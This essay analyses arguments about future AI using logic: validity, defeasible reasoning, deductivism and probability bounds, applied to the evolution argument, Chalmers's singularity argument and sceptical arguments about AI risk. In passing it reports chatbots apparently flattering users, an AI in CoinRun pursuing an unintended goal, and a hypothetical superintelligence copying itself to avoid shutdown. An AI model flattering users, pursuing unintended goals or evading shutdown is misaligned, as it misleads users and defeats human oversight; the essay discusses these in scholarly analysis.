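# The limits of validity checks for non-deductive arguments about future AI

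## What a validity check tests, and how people argue about future AI

In logic, an argument is a set of statements made up of premises and the conclusion they are meant to support. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. Validity does not depend on the subject matter or on anyone's opinion of the conclusion, which makes checking for it attractive in a heated debate like the one about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Informed people disagree about whether highly capable AI systems would stay under human control, and even about whether the question deserves much attention.

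Most arguments about future AI are not attempts at proof. People generalise from earlier technologies, compare AI with aircraft or biological evolution, cite experts, or argue that the burden of proof is on the other side. Such arguments can fail a validity check even when they give real support to their conclusions. Worthless ones fail it too, so a verdict of "invalid" does not distinguish between them. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed other tools for evaluating these arguments, including models of an argument's parts, lists of standard questions, formal accounts of how one argument defeats another, and probabilistic measures of strength.

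### Validity and soundness

Suppose that everyone on the night shift has a key to the building, and that Dana works the night shift. It follows that Dana has a key. The argument is valid because the conclusion must be true if both premises are true. But if the manager stopped issuing keys to new staff last month, the first premise is false, and Dana may not have a key. The argument is then still valid but not sound, because a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true.

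Validity is also monotonic, which means that no added premise can make a valid argument invalid. If an argument from premises S to conclusion C is valid, then C holds in every possible situation where all of S holds. Adding a premise p can rule out some of these situations but cannot add any, so C still holds in all that remain. In symbols, if S ⊨ C, then S ∪ {p} ⊨ C.

This is true even of an added premise that contradicts the conclusion. Add "Dana has no key" to the example, and no possible situation makes all three premises true. There is then no situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, so the argument stays valid, in an empty way, and can never be sound. What the news about Dana does is show that one of the original premises was false. New information can damage a valid argument only by way of its premises. (An added premise can turn an invalid argument into a valid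 one, a move with complications of its own.)

### Support short of proof

In *The “Logic” of Informal Logic*, Blair (2007) prefers to treat “deductive” and “inductive” as names for standards of evaluation rather than types of argument. A critic can apply either standard to any argument, asking whether the premises guarantee the conclusion and, if they do not, how probable they make it. On this view, an argument that fails a validity check has failed the deductive standard but may still meet the inductive one. Blair's own question is whether there are further standards, and most of the theorists he surveys think there are. Most of these theorists test whether the step from premises to conclusion can withstand criticism.

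The Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running series of interviews with scientists and technologists, contains AI examples of the main types of argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down its guests' arguments about AI into premises and conclusions.

An inductive argument generalises from observed cases to others. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and gave this as one reason to think the catastrophic risks of AI are manageable.

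An argument from analogy applies a conclusion about one case to a similar one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and AI pessimist, compared keeping a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) under control forever to building a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out such a machine, and he concluded that permanent safety is also impossible to guarantee.

The conclusion of a presumptive argument stands for now, and it is up to the other side to raise a relevant doubt. The investor Marc Andreessen argued partly in this way when he said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that it is extraordinary to claim AI will destroy humanity. Anyone who accepts this will set the claim aside until someone produces such proof.

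All three arguments are defeasible. Each may give real support to its conclusion, but new information can remove that support even if every premise stays true. Monotonicity rules this out for a valid argument. Blair takes an everyday example from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton: John's hat is not on the peg, so John has left the house. The inference is reasonable as it stands, but there are two ways to undermine it.

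Blair reports the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as hearing John singing in the kitchen. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the premise no longer supports the conclusion. For example, if John lent the hat to his brother this morning, the empty peg is no longer evidence of where John is, though he may still be out. In both cases the premise remains true, because the hat is still missing from the peg.

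Yampolskiy's argument is an undercutting defeater for LeCun's, although the two never debated each other on the podcast. Yampolskiy held that existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, allow no second chance. LeCun may well be right that countermeasures followed every past breakthrough, but they came from people who had lived through the first failures, so the record is a poor guide to a failure that nobody survives. A rebutting defeater might instead be direct evidence that a particular AI-enabled attack has no workable defence. An optimist needs a different reply to each, since more historical examples of successful countermeasures would not answer Yampolskiy.

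### The evolution argument

One defeasible argument that has received unusual attention comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Their comparison with evolution helps explain why they think developers would fail to give such a system the intended goals.

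*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains the mechanism using squirrels. A squirrel that wanted to pass on its genes and stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring would need a brain that understood winter, food and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. A blind urge to hoard nuts could evolve much more easily, and it worked. Human appetites originated in a similar way. A link between the taste of sugar and pleasure could evolve more easily than a concept of nutrition, and in the ancestral environment sweetness was a good enough sign of useful food.

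Such substitutes work well until the environment changes. Once people had the technology, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories, and contraception, which lets them enjoy sex without having children. *IABIED Book Review* (IABIED is the book's title in initials) recounts how Yudkowsky and Soares present these cases through two aliens who try to predict what evolved humans will want. One expects humans to care only about genetic fitness, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to have children. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that merely used to go along with fitness.

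The authors then apply the pattern to AI. Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI system. They use gradient descent, which adjusts billions of internal numbers step by step so that the system's behaviour scores better. According to the supplement, this tends to favour whatever mechanism most easily improves the score, as selection did. Its authors suspect that this has already happened on a small scale in chatbots, which seem to have acquired an urge to flatter users instead of the helpfulness their makers wanted. The steps of the evolution argument are as follows.

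1. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring whatever traits raised genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes.
2. The humans it produced do not pursue genetic fitness. They pursue things that once went along with it, as sucralose and contraception show.
3. Training shapes AIs in a similar way, by strengthening whatever internal workings score well.
4. So training will probably produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for.

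Readers have drawn different conclusions from the book. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents the book as arguing that developers will almost certainly fail to give AIs drives that stay in line with human well-being outside training. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, paraphrases the lesson as the claim that training an AI does not let anyone foresee what it will want long afterwards. The second claim does not imply the first, because an unpredictable goal might be harmless. Concluding that the AI will want something bad for us also requires the premise that very few of the possible goals are good for humans, which the book argues for separately. The book's own wording, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", is stronger than step 4. The more modest conclusion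 in step 4 is the better test case here because it needs less support from the comparison with evolution.

Three questions about the argument are easy to confuse. One is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It does not follow with certainty, because all three premises could be true and developers could still end up with AIs that pursue the intended goals, since they can test and correct their systems in ways that natural selection could not. A single coherent scenario like this makes the argument invalid, however unlikely the scenario is.

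Whether the premises are true is a separate question. A biologist could assess the first two without any opinion about AI. The third is less clear, because "in a similar way" could mean a loose resemblance, which almost everyone would accept, or a close one, which many would deny.

How confident to be in the conclusion is a further question, because it depends on everything else a person knows. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with a video game called CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Someone could think the comparison with evolution is worthless and still believe step 4 because of results like this one. Another person could find the comparison apt but doubt step 4 because of evidence about how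 well later training methods work. Neither would be making a logical mistake, and a validity check would not help decide between them.

### What speakers leave unsaid

So far the evolution argument has appeared in tidy steps, but people seldom talk like that. The study by Koçak and colleagues gives some idea of how far they depart from this. It covers nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, then separately listed the guest's conclusions from each summary, the premises behind them and how they were linked. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and settled on a final one.

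The models marked every premise as stated or unstated and assigned it one of five types. The examples below paraphrase premises from the guests quoted above.

| Type of premise | Example | Share left unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | 9.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 4.9% |
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will filter out manipulative messages | 32.3% |
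| Definitional | Permanent control of a superintelligence amounts to a perpetual safety machine | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof | 42.5% |

The final set held 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. For 76.0% of them, the supporting argument contained at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. A typical argument had four to seven premises. Factual premises were the most common, at 40.9% of all premises, followed by causal ones at 28.4%. Guests stated nearly all their facts and forecasts but left out many of their values, definitions and causal claims.

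The 76% figure depends partly on which premises the models treated as necessary. Unspoken premises can't be observed, so the models inferred them by assuming that the speaker meant to be coherent, and their instructions told them to check that all the necessary premises were present. To test the results, the researchers had two doctoral students extract arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries and then judge the models' versions. In the first round, on output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. In the second, on output from June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented. These results are reassuring about the step from summary to argument, but less so about the step before it, because models also wrote the summaries. Approving a finished reconstruction is also easier than arriving at the same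 one independently. One student remarked that points they had listed as separate conclusions often appeared in the models' version as premises of a larger argument, and thought that two human readers might well differ in the same way. The arguments also come from guests of a single podcast, who are not a random sample of people who argue about AI.

Even with a generous allowance for error, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to check arguments as spoken. Most of them will probably fail if the test is applied only to the words used, often because the speaker skipped something that seemed obvious. Such a failure reflects how people talk and is weak evidence of how well they reason. A checker who fills the gaps first is testing a text that they have partly written.

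Filling in an argument's missing premises does not always make it valid. Every premise in LeCun's chain was explicit, but the step from past countermeasures to future ones was still a generalisation that could fail. Yampolskiy left one premise unstated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Even with that premise added, his argument infers that something cannot happen because it never has. Koçak and colleagues do not count how many of the chains in their study are valid. They say that they did not evaluate the reasoning, and their symbol for the link between premises and conclusion can mean anything from "leads to" to "entails".

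Among opposing speakers on existential risk, 40.1% of the basic disagreements were over claims about causes and another 25.7% were over forecasts. If that is right, much of the dispute is about whether premises are true, which a validity check doesn't test. But the classification has no separate category for disputes over whether a premise is good grounds for a conclusion, as the authors acknowledge. It counts Yampolskiy's point that history offers no guide where there is no second chance as a factual disagreement, although the point is a textbook undercutting defeater. Disputes about the inference itself may therefore be undercounted.

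### "Local validity"

A dispute of that sort arose over the evolution argument in 2025, after the philosopher William MacAskill published a critical review of the book. MacAskill summarised the argument as a direct step from evolution to unpredictable and misaligned AI goals, and responded by listing differences between evolution and AI training. A reader objected in an online forum that this summary left out premises the book relies on, namely that some flaws in an AI's goals are hard to spot or repair, and that some would appear only after the AI had reflected on itself or built successors.

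A commenter defended MacAskill by arguing that "local validity" is not a reliable concept for arguments like these. The online essay *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* defines a step in a proof as locally valid if it generally yields only true statements from true ones, whether or not the final conclusion is true. The commenter pointed out that people in this debate are offering defeasible, rule-of-thumb arguments, not proofs. Suppose an author believes X because of A, considers an objection B, and answers B with C. The commenter thought that a critic who finds C unconvincing may fairly report that the author relies mostly on A and that A is not enough to establish X. The reader who had raised the objection accepted the point about local validity.

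The commenter is right on the narrow question. A defeasible step can always lead from truth to falsehood, so a test for steps that never do so will reject careful ones along with careless ones. But the same essay also says people should care whether an argument is good or bad independently of whether they like its conclusion, and that applies to A, B and C as much as to any theorem. The commenter's way of summarising can also leave out parts of the argument that readers need. Someone who reads only that the author relies on A will not learn that C exists, and so cannot judge whether the critic was right to dismiss it. In this case C would include the claims about flaws that are hard to find or repair, which the reader who objected thought the book's argument mostly relied on.

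## Putting a non-deductive argument into valid form

The evolution argument fails a validity check, and anyone who still wants to use it can either accept this or rewrite it. The usual rewrites add a premise that links the evidence to the conclusion, weaken the conclusion to "probably", or add a clause that sets exceptions aside. Step 4 already contains "probably", so to see what the word adds, we can start with the stronger conclusion that training will produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for.

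Leaving the argument invalid keeps it close to what people mean when they compare AI training with evolution, and critics can still test it. Šuster (2018), in *On a Consequence in a Broad Sense*, recommends looking for plausible counterexamples, situations in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the evolution argument, the obvious candidate is a future in which developers find the unwanted goals and correct them. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how plausible that future is, so the uncertainty remains in the step from premises to conclusion.

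### Adding a linking premise

The simplest repair is to write the missing step down as a premise:

- If steps 1 to 3 are true, training will produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for.

This linking premise makes the argument valid by giving it the form "P; if P, then C; therefore C", which logicians call modus ponens. But adding such a premise makes any argument valid, however bad. The philosopher Trudy Govier offered "Roses are red, violets are blue; therefore Ed loves Sue" as a counterexample to the view that all arguments are deductive. In *Johnson on the Metaphysics of Argument*, Groarke (2002) replied by adding the premise "If roses are red and violets are blue, then Ed loves Sue", which makes the argument valid but which hardly anyone would accept. Groarke prefers a more specific missing premise where the context suggests one, and uses the bare conditional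 only when it doesn't. He thinks it is fair to attribute the conditional to the speaker, because nobody can conclude C from P while rejecting "if P, then C".

The repair gives a dissenter a definite sentence to reject, but it leaves the uncertainty as large as before. In elementary logic, a conditional is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. The linking premise is therefore false in exactly the situations that made the original argument invalid. A critic who used to object that the conclusion does not follow, because developers might correct unwanted goals, can now object that the linking premise may be false for the same reason. (How much this doubt should lower confidence in the conclusion is a question about probability.)

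This kind of conditional also expresses support poorly, because it is true whenever its "then" part is true. Groarke points out that a logician who believed Ed loved Sue could defend the premise about roses and violets on that basis. Similarly, someone convinced by the CoinRun experiment that training produces unwanted goals would have to accept the linking premise, even if they thought evolution was irrelevant to AI.

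A general rule is a better added premise because people can test it against other cases. One candidate is "Any process that shapes minds by strengthening whatever scores well produces minds that pursue something other than the score." The conclusion then follows from the rule and step 3 alone, and the facts about humans in steps 1 and 2 become evidence for the rule. But inferring a rule about all minds from one species is still a generalisation, so the argument still has a non-deductive step, now in the support for the rule. The rule is also too strong, since a single exception would refute it.

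Groarke encounters the same difficulty in a weather forecast example that Šuster discusses. A forecaster says it will rain tomorrow, and a listener concludes that it will. Groarke makes the argument valid by adding a premise he calls silly, that the forecaster is never wrong. He then considers a milder version, with the premise that the forecaster is usually accurate and the conclusion that it will probably rain.

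### "Probably" and Hempel's problem

The milder version of the evolution argument has a much more believable premise: processes that select for results usually produce minds that pursue something else. AI training is such a process, so it will probably produce AIs that pursue something else. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found a serious problem with arguments of this form, although this one looks valid and its conclusion is modest.

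Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, imagines a patient, John Jones, who has a streptococcus infection and receives penicillin. Almost all infections treated this way clear up quickly, so Jones is almost certain to recover quickly. Hempel then groups Jones's case with all the treated cases that do not clear up quickly. Almost every case in that group fails to clear up quickly, so by the same reasoning Jones is almost certain not to recover quickly. The premises of both arguments are true, but their conclusions are incompatible.

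Unlike that group, Hempel's next example is not contrived. One urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and 999 other urns hold only black balls. Someone draws a numbered ticket to choose an urn, then draws a ball from that urn. Over the whole procedure, the chance of a white ball is 1/1000 × 99/100, or 0.00099, so it is practically certain that the ball will not be white. But if the ticket picks the urn with the white balls, the draw is also a draw from that urn, where the chance of white is 0.99, so it is practically certain that the ball will be white.

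The form "almost all F are G; x is F; so x is almost certain to be G" is not valid, because two arguments of this form can have true premises but conclusions that cannot both be true. Adding a linking premise to each argument would make both valid, but then at least one of the linking premises would have to be false. This conflict cannot arise when the premise says "all" instead of "almost all", because if all F are G and x is F, then x cannot also belong to a group with no G in it.

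Arguments about AI are open to the same conflict. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that both of these generalisations are true:

- Almost all minds shaped by selection for results pursue something other than those results.
- Almost all products that engineers test and repair before release work as the engineers intended.

A future AI could fall under both the generalisation about selection and the one about engineering. If its developers intend it to pursue a particular goal, the first makes it almost certain that the AI will not pursue that goal, and the second makes it almost certain that it will. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore accept all of each other's premises and still reach opposite conclusions.

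In the urn example, someone who knows which urn the ball is coming from should follow the argument based on that urn, because the other 999 are irrelevant. The standard rule, which Hempel later adopted, is to use all the available evidence. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, illustrates it with a man who is between fifty and sixty, and also between fifty-five and sixty-five. Each range gives a different chance that he will live another fifteen years. Someone who knows both facts should use the range from fifty-five to sixty. The corresponding group for AI would be minds shaped by selection and then tested and repaired by engineers. Today's chatbots belong to this group, but people disagree about how much we can infer from them about far more capable systems.

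Suppes was suspicious of the rule, partly because deductive logic has nothing like it. Deductive logic doesn't need one, because neglected evidence cannot make a valid argument invalid. His solution was to state each probability together with the evidence it is based on. Unwanted goals may be likely *given* selection for results and also unlikely *given* testing and repair. These statements do not conflict, but neither is enough to predict how likely unwanted goals are in a system that fits both descriptions.

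Even if each of several conclusions is probably true, it also does not follow that they are probably all true. In Šuster's example of a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket will very probably lose, but one of them must win. Similarly, showing that each of many safety problems is probably solvable does not show that all of them probably are.

### Chalmers and "absent defeaters"

Another way to make a bold conclusion easier to defend is to list what could prevent it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) did this in *The Singularity* for the claim that AI will lead to superintelligence. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for artificial intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.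 His argument, slightly reworded, is as follows.

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers defines defeaters as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. His defeaters are events or circumstances in the world, unlike Pollock's, which are reasons for doubt. They include disasters, active prevention and lack of interest. A nuclear war might set technology back a long way, or people might decide that superintelligence was a bad idea and stop the research.

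The clause "absent defeaters" makes the step from "can" to "will" valid. One of Chalmers's arguments for his first premise is that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that emulating it would produce AI. Because people may never use that capacity, the conclusion that there will be AI follows only with the clause added. If the capacity goes unused, then by definition there was a defeater.

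A philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk was unimpressed. By his account, Chalmers said in the discussion that a defeater was more or less any human or natural obstacle to AI. The argument would then show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is true of almost any event. He also accused Chalmers of shifting the burden of proof by asking doubters why greater intelligence would be impossible instead of giving reasons to expect it.

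The objection is fair to the definition as he reported it, but the printed definition is narrower. Chalmers says that not everything that would prevent superintelligence counts as a defeater, because counting everything would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He also gives separate arguments for each premise.

The clause has content if some possible future contains neither defeaters nor superintelligence, and Chalmers describes one. His argument for the third premise assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in that argument. It would fail if a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21% above where it started. The designers in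 this scenario are willing, well equipped and undisturbed, but they lack the capacity to go further. Since there is no defeater, the third premise is false in this scenario, so the clause leaves the argument open to refutation.

Resource limits are harder to classify. Suppose each generation of AI needs ten times as much computing power as the last, and progress stops when the world runs out of chips and electricity. Perhaps the designers had the capacity to go further but circumstances were unfavourable, or perhaps they never had the capacity. In a 2010 footnote, Chalmers acknowledged that resource limits could be classified either way, and thought the choice would not matter much for his purposes. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, he listed them among the defeaters. This protects the argument from an outcome that many people would take as evidence against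 it, and the conclusion rules out less as more kinds of slowdown are counted as resource limits.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the commentators, raised a different objection, that a defeater is likely. In Chalmers's account, Prinz began with Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. Prinz suggested that if superintelligence is likely, it has probably happened already, and humans are probably simulated beings whose creators would destroy them before they became a threat. More ordinary disasters, such as disease or war, might also intervene. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators, who would have no need to end them. About the ordinary disasters, he said "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

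Prinz's objection does not refute Chalmers's conclusion but makes it less useful. "There will be superintelligence absent defeaters" can be true and far from trivial even if a defeater is almost certain. Someone deciding how much to prepare for superintelligence also needs to know how likely the defeaters are, and Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI cannot settle that.

An exception clause has a similar effect on the evolution argument. The conclusion becomes "Absent defeaters, training will produce AIs that do not pursue what their developers trained them for." To be valid, the argument still needs a linking premise with the same clause. If a defeater is anything that leads an AI to pursue the intended goal, the conclusion is empty. If the only defeater is developers finding and correcting unwanted goals, the conclusion has content, because someone who thinks that training instils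 the intended goals without any correction would deny it. But an optimist who relies entirely on testing and correction could accept it. To answer that optimist, Yudkowsky and Soares need their further claim that some flaws are hard to spot or repair.

### Three sceptical arguments in numbered premises

Writing an argument out in premises can help its critics as much as its supporters. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, did this for three arguments against focusing on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They drew the arguments mostly from the press, interviews and blogs, and aimed for plausible reconstructions without attributing every premise to a particular person.

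The Distraction Argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Slightly shortened, their version is as follows.

1. The discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects: more hype and investment in AI; technology executives dominating policy discussions while advocating self-regulation; AI companies framing public debate around future risks; and politicians focusing legislation on possible future developments.
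2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. So the discourse distracts from addressing those harms.

Premise 2 is a linking premise that makes the argument valid. Swoboda and colleagues set out to assess validity as well as soundness, but there is nothing to criticise in this argument's form. They ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They also argue that politicians have not neglected present harms, noting that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

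They dispute premise 2, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and that concern about extinction may even increase interest in other AI risks. They also challenge the conclusion directly, with evidence that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They judge the argument's claims to be largely unsupported.

The numbered form makes these criticisms easy to follow, but it does not ensure that each is directed at the right premise. Premise 1 only lists effects, so whether higher investment would distract anyone bears only on premise 2, yet the researchers discuss it under both. They also concede that the four effects could cause some distraction, though not necessarily a significant amount. Their version of the conclusion does not specify how much. If any distraction is enough, premise 2 is easy to defend but the conclusion is not very interesting, whereas if the distraction has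 to be large, premise 2 needs far more evidence. The argument is valid on both readings, so a validity check would not reveal the ambiguity.

The Argument from Human Frailty has a problem closer to the one Chalmers tried to avoid. Its first premise is that AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or lack of foresight. Using two linking premises, it concludes that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios like an AI takeover, because reducing human failings is worthwhile anyway and would reduce the risk.

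Swoboda and colleagues suggest a possible exception, in which separate research groups each act reasonably but their results combine dangerously. They see some merit in a defender's possible reply that failing to coordinate is itself a human failing, but point out that the premise becomes trivial if every technological disaster counts as human failing by definition. It then gives no guidance about which failings to correct, and finding out might require the research on takeover scenarios that the argument was meant to make unnecessary.

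The form does matter in Swoboda and colleagues' third reconstruction, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence could arise only by passing several checkpoints, such as the decision to build it or to give it access to weapons, and that each checkpoint gives humans an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the risk. Its conclusion is that humans can prevent the threat. This is invalid as written, because if some checkpoints only let humans mitigate the threat, and none let them prevent it, the premises could be true and the conclusion false. Swoboda and colleagues do not mention this gap. Their main criticism is that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints, by hacking into weapons systems or copying itself to avoid shutdown, and that rival developers may not cooperate at the earlier ones. Deleting "or mitigate" would make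 the argument valid but would not answer that criticism.

### Does a good argument have to be valid?

Philosophers call the view behind these repairs deductivism. Godden, in *Deductivism as an interpretive strategy*, distinguishes evaluative deductivism, according to which all good arguments are deductively valid, from interpretive deductivism, according to which everyday arguments are best understood as attempts at deductive ones. If the evaluative claim were true, it would support the interpretive one, since people generally try to argue well. Godden rejects the evaluative claim because there are several standards of evidence, and not all of them reduce to validity. He therefore thinks a deductive reading is justified only if the arguer is aiming at the deductive standard or ought to be. Chalmers's numbered argument easily meets this condition, but LeCun's remark that countermeasures have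 followed past breakthroughs does not.

Groarke defends deductivism as a general method. Treating every argument as deductive avoids having to decide whether the speaker meant it that way, which is often unclear. Looking for missing premises also reveals hidden assumptions. One objection is that arguments vary in strength while validity is all or nothing. Groarke replies that the variation lies in how acceptable the premises are.

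Another objection is that there can be good arguments on both sides of a question. Groarke imagines two credible witnesses, Paula and Louis, who name different culprits. Each witness's testimony, combined with the premise that it is reliable, gives a valid argument with plausible premises. Because the conclusions conflict, at least one witness must be unreliable, so at least one argument has a false premise. Hempel's examples cannot be handled this way because all their stated premises are true. Groarke could add a linking premise to each of Hempel's arguments and reject one of them, but he would first need to know which statistic to rely on, and validity does not settle that.

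In *What is Wrong with Deductivism?*, Bermejo-Luque (2020) argues against the evaluative claim. She admits that it is hard to refute by example, because a deductivist can always add the conditional that makes an argument valid. But this makes every inference valid, so it is a poor way to tell good inferences from bad. In her own account, the link between premises and conclusion is not a further premise, and the strength of a good inference should match the strength of the speaker's claim. Suppose someone sees John's car outside his house and concludes that he is at home. The reasoning is bad if they mean that he must be at home, but good if they mean that he presumably is. She concludes that people's arguments can be interpreted fairly without making them deductive, and that evaluative deductivism is therefore wrong. Her alternative shows that a deductive reading is optional, but not that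 the deductive standard is mistaken. She says that little more is possible against what is, at bottom, an intuition about the meaning of "follows".

As Bermejo-Luque describes it, Fábio Shecaira's "methodological deductivism" advises speakers to add whatever premises would make an argument valid, whenever they can, because this makes their reasoning easier to scrutinise. In his example, Jones, a politician running for re-election, predicts that unemployment will fall, and the argument concludes that his prediction can't be trusted. The added premise is that nobody can trust a politician's optimistic prediction, in an election year, about a problem that the politician's party has vowed to solve. Bermejo-Luque agrees that adding this premise makes the argument easier to examine, but doubts that it makes the argument valid, since Jones might be under oath or talking to a close friend. A strict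 deductivist could answer that the premise, read literally, allows no such exceptions. The argument would then be valid, but the premise would probably be false.

Chalmers's experience gives some support to the practical claim. He had numbered his premises so that anyone who rejected his conclusion would have to be clear about which ones they denied. He calls this "partially successful", because three of the seven wholeheartedly sceptical commentators engaged with the arguments in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases in intelligence could approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every increase to be at least a fixed size, so the objection, as stated, did not apply to his argument. McDermott could still deny that increases of that size would continue, but he would then be disputing a premise. This is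 only one symposium, and nobody knows how the same critics would have responded to ordinary prose, but it illustrates what Shecaira has in mind.

No useful version of the evaluative claim is defensible. Applying it to arguments as people give them rules out good forecasts along with bad ones, while allowing any argument to be made valid by adding a linking premise means that it rules out none. The interpretive claim also fails as a general rule, though Godden's test allows deductive readings of particular arguments. Xie (2023), in *Reconstructive Deductivism and Its Misapplication*, criticizes arguments on both sides of the dispute and likewise concludes that neither of two versions of reconstructive deductivism is an adequate theory of everyday argument.

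Shecaira's practical claim holds up better if the added premise is specific enough to discuss. In the Distraction Argument, premise 2 only connects four effects to a conclusion. A more informative premise would be that public attention to AI is limited, so any attention future risks gain is taken from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues had to identify that assumption themselves before they could dispute it.

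## What a valid argument guarantees when its premises are uncertain

Chalmers's argument about superintelligence is valid, but few people would be certain of all three of its premises. Someone might instead give each premise a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of 0.9. Validity guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are, but this still limits how low that person's credence in the conclusion can reasonably be.

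Edgington (1995) introduces the limit in *The Logic of Uncertainty* with a story about a student called John. A notice says that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying off to an appointment elsewhere, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. His argument is valid, but notices can be wrong and Bright may have been lying. If John is 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

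### Adams's bound

The rule behind this answer is that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. A claim's improbability, written u, is 1 minus its probability. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The rule is usually named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, who according to Edgington was the first to see its importance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes the original proof to Suppes, in 1966. The proof takes three steps.

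1. If a valid argument has one premise, the conclusion is true in every situation where the premise is true. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the premise.
2. Joining several premises with "and" turns them into one long premise. So the conclusion is at least as probable as the claim that all the premises are true.
3. That claim is false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of this is at most the sum of the separate chances, and it equals the sum only if no two premises can be false together.

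Edgington illustrates the last step with two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1. However they lie, they overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

If three premises each have a probability of 0.9, their improbabilities add up to 0.3, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.7. This holds whether or not the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. Many people would instead multiply 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 to get 0.729, which is the probability that all three premises are true if they are independent. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, and the probability that all three are true is 0.7. If they are always false together, it is 0.9. Chalmers's premises are probably between these extremes,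 since a reason to doubt one of them, such as diminishing returns to intelligence, may be a reason to doubt another.

The lower bound on the conclusion's probability falls as premises are added. With ten premises at 0.9, the improbabilities add up to 1 and the bound is zero. Adams and Levine proved that if every premise is essential to the argument, the conclusion's probability can be as low as this bound. Šuster's lottery is an example, because the conclusion that every ticket will lose has a probability of zero. Redundant premises should be left out of the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that adding a fourth premise with an improbability of 1/11 to three others like it raises the upper bound on the conclusion's improbability from 3/11 to 4/11, even if the conclusion already followed from the first three.

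If an argument is invalid, confidence in its premises sets no minimum for confidence in its conclusion. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. These premises entail that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue, so you must be at least 70% sure that she will. But if the three are playing tennis, and you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, Edgington notes that you can consistently have any degree of confidence that Mary will beat Sue. The premises may still be good evidence about that match, but how good depends on facts about tennis.

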